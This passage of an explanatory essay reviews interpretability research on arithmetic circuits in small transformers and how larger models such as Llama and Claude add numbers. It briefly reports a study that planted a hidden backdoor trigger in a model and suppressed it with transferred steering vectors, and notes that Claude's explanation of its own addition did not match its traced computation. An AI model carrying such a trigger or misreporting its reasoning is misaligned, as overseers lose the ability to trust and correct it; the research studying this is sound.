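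One remedy is to stop the copied parts from changing. Quirke and colleagues approximated this by restoring their original weights every 100 training steps. When they restored only the attention heads, a six-digit model made 3 errors per million in addition and 8 in subtraction. When they restored the MLP layers too, it made 17 in addition and 3,120 in subtraction. Six-digit models that were free to adapt their copied weights made at most 3 errors per million in addition and 5 in subtraction.

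Quirke and colleagues concluded that the copied weights need freedom to adapt. The result for attention heads alone is more encouraging, since 11 errors per million is not far from their usual standard. But it comes from one run, and the MLP layers in that model could still change, so researchers would have to verify those layers again.

The 2026 revision also weakens the case for copying because it reports that mixed models Quirke and colleagues trained from scratch share nodes between addition and subtraction too, so the sharing is not a benefit of starting from a verified circuit. Copying may still save researchers time, because they know where the addition sub-tasks were before training. Nobody has measured how much, and in 2024 it did not save enough for the researchers to call any mixed model known-good.

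### The hopes for language models

In the 2024 trust paper, Quirke and colleagues suggested that developers could build known-good parts into LLMs, or find the nodes an LLM uses for arithmetic and replace faulty ones with verified ones. Small teams could build the parts. In time, the approach might extend from arithmetic to logic and perhaps even to ethical decisions. They admitted that their method needs a lot of human effort.

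Even for addition, about two years passed between the known-good verdict and the experiments that confirmed the long carry. More teams could share the work, but someone would still have to join the parts together, which is where the subtraction experiment ran into trouble. Logic is a natural next step because, like arithmetic, it has formal rules, which honesty and ethical decisions lack.

It is also odd to repair arithmetic inside an LLM. If a user needs an exact sum, the LLM can run a calculator program, which uses less compute and is easier to verify than any circuit inside the model.

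None of these proposals appears in the 2026 revision. Its introduction keeps only the statement that, with the right training and data, larger LLMs "could in principle adopt the same mechanisms". This leaves open whether any of them has done so.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of small teams building trusted parts, in a different form. It proposes that users should rely on many specialised models instead of one general one. "Judge" models would score the specialists on qualities such as accuracy or legality, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable one. A small team could then compete by building a model that excels at one thing.

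This avoids the problem with copied circuits, because a router passes text between models and leaves their weights alone. A model that someone has tested stays the same when it joins the system. But the test is much weaker than the known-good standard. Quirke and colleagues want to choose models by what they do well "rather than how they work internally", so a judge that sees only good answers could miss a rare failure just as an ordinary accuracy score does. (Martian, where Quirke and several of his co-authors work, sells a model router, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.)

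### Carrying over methods instead of circuits

Quirke's other recent projects rely on transferring methods to large models, which is less demanding than transferring circuits. Researchers can move a circuit into a large model only if that model works in a compatible way, but they can move a method as long as the same experiments give reliable results there, even if the results are different.

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) tested interpretability methods on a task between arithmetic and ordinary language. The model reads a request and a description of a database table, then writes a query in the database language SQL. For example, "Show me the salary from employees" becomes SELECT salary FROM employees. They trained three existing language models on this task, with 33 million, 500 million and one billion parameters, compared with about ten million in Quirke's arithmetic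 models. According to the 2026 revision, the project reused parts of the framework that Quirke and colleagues had built for describing and testing arithmetic sub-tasks.

One lesson from arithmetic carried over well. Harrasse and colleagues changed the names in either the request or the table description and checked how the answer changed. They found that the smallest model took table names from the description and column names from the request, a shortcut that works only when the two use identical names. So they wrote new questions with synonyms, such as "earnings" for a column called "salary". Quirke had dealt with carry cascades similarly.

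The search for circuits was less successful. Harrasse and colleagues estimated which connections mattered most, kept the attention heads involved and ablated the others. The smallest model then had an accuracy of 75% to 98%, depending on the task, but the larger models had only 5–10%.

To improve accuracy, they kept every head in any layer that contained an important one. This raised accuracy in the 500-million-parameter model to 72%. But the resulting circuits explain very little about the models because they include most of the layers, 14 of 24 in that model and 14 of 16 in the billion-parameter model.

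The choice of ablation also mattered. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced outputs with averages, as in the arithmetic work, the circuits they found performed about as well as random circuits of the same size. They therefore relied mainly on replacing outputs with zeros, which gave larger circuits that did beat random ones. A test that distinguishes good circuits from bad ones in an addition model may fail on other tasks, so researchers have to recheck it for each new kind of task.

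In October 2025, Quirke and three colleagues at Martian turned the idea of learning from small models into a policy proposal. In *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), they propose that governments require any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The company would train the analog on the same data as the large model and also train it to imitate the large model's outputs, a process called distillation. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, and anyone could download and study it. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

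The proposal depends on whether findings from the analog apply to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite two main experiments, both about steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour.

- Narmeen Oozeer, one of the four authors, and other colleagues planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 500 million parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They trained a small network to translate the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. There, it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%.
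- Andrew Lee and colleagues found that models from 1 to 70 billion parameters arrange their tokens in very similar geometric patterns. They used this similarity to move steering vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

These are good results, but the vectors moved to models at most eight times larger, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog. The translation also requires access to the large model's internal values, so outside researchers could find a vector in the analog but only the company could apply it. Upadhyay and colleagues describe transfer as reliable when making their case, but when discussing risks they call the research behind it "nascent" and note that large models may behave in ways that small ones do not.

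A steering vector can also work without anyone knowing the algorithm it interferes with, so evidence that vectors transfer is not evidence that circuits do. In the 2026 revision, Quirke and colleagues write that "we make no transfer claim" about their circuit, because frontier LLMs add in a different way.

### How large language models add

The evidence they cite is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers. For 36+59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates how big the answer is. The other uses something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which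 did not match the computation they had traced.

The lookup for the last digit resembles the digit sum in Quirke's models, but the rough estimate is unlike anything in them. It replaces the carry, the part that Quirke and colleagues worked hardest to understand.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found another method in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer's MLP.

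Llama represents each number as positions on several circles, as Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains. (Goodfire is the interpretability company behind the research.) Each position is the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. To add 6 and 8, separate groups of neurons work on separate circles:

- On the circle for 2, the remainders are 0 and 0, which gives 0.
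- On the circle for 5, they are 1 and 3, which gives 4.
- On the circle for 10, they are 6 and 8, which gives 14, or 4 after dropping the ten.

Larger circles narrow down the size of the answer, and only 14 fits them all. The circle for 10 holds the same information as Quirke's digit sum for the units column. But the account includes nothing like his three-valued carry, which Llama needs less here because it can write 14 or 114 as a single token, so it doesn't have to produce the first digit before computing the rest. Feucht and colleagues tested ordinary addition only with numbers up to 100, so their results don't show how Llama handles a long cascade of carries.

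This supports the 2024 hopes in one respect, because researchers can find a compact addition module that a large model uses for several tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of 6+8 into a question about months, Llama often answered February. But their account is still far from the known-good standard. To steer the answers reliably, they had to make the signals on the circles many times stronger than normal, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

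Replacing faulty parts looks less promising. Llama often gets questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result from questions it had answered wrongly into ordinary sums, the correct total (30, in this example) came out 63% of the time. In those cases Llama had added correctly and made the mistake later, when it turned the number back into a month, so a perfect adder would not have helped.

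Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, came closer to testing a repair. On a harder set of month questions, with totals up to 96, Llama got 36.3% right. They trained it to place the two input numbers more exactly on their circles, without training it on the right answers, and its score rose to 73.3%. When they copied just the improved positions into the original model, it scored only 37.3%. They found that most of the improvement came from other changes made during training. Researchers therefore can't assume that improving one component would repair the calculation.

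Ordinary training on the right answers, which needs no knowledge of circles, reached almost the same score, 71.9%. This raises the question of whether the extra understanding was worth having, and two leading researchers disagreed about a similar question in late 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued for a pragmatic approach. Because attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks have progressed slowly and powerful AI may arrive soon, he thinks researchers should choose problems that matter for safety, measure their progress on them, and use the simplest method that works. He would value a partial explanation that helps to catch a deceptive model more than a complete explanation of a toy model. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. He argued that a method that works on today's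 tests may fail on a new model, and that people who don't know why it worked can't tell when it will fail. He also thinks the ambitious approach is making measurable progress, for example by training models with so few connections that their circuits are small enough to test thoroughly. The known-good standard needs the kind of understanding Gao wants, but a steering vector that transfers from an analog to a frontier model could be useful by Nanda's standard even if nobody found the circuit behind it.
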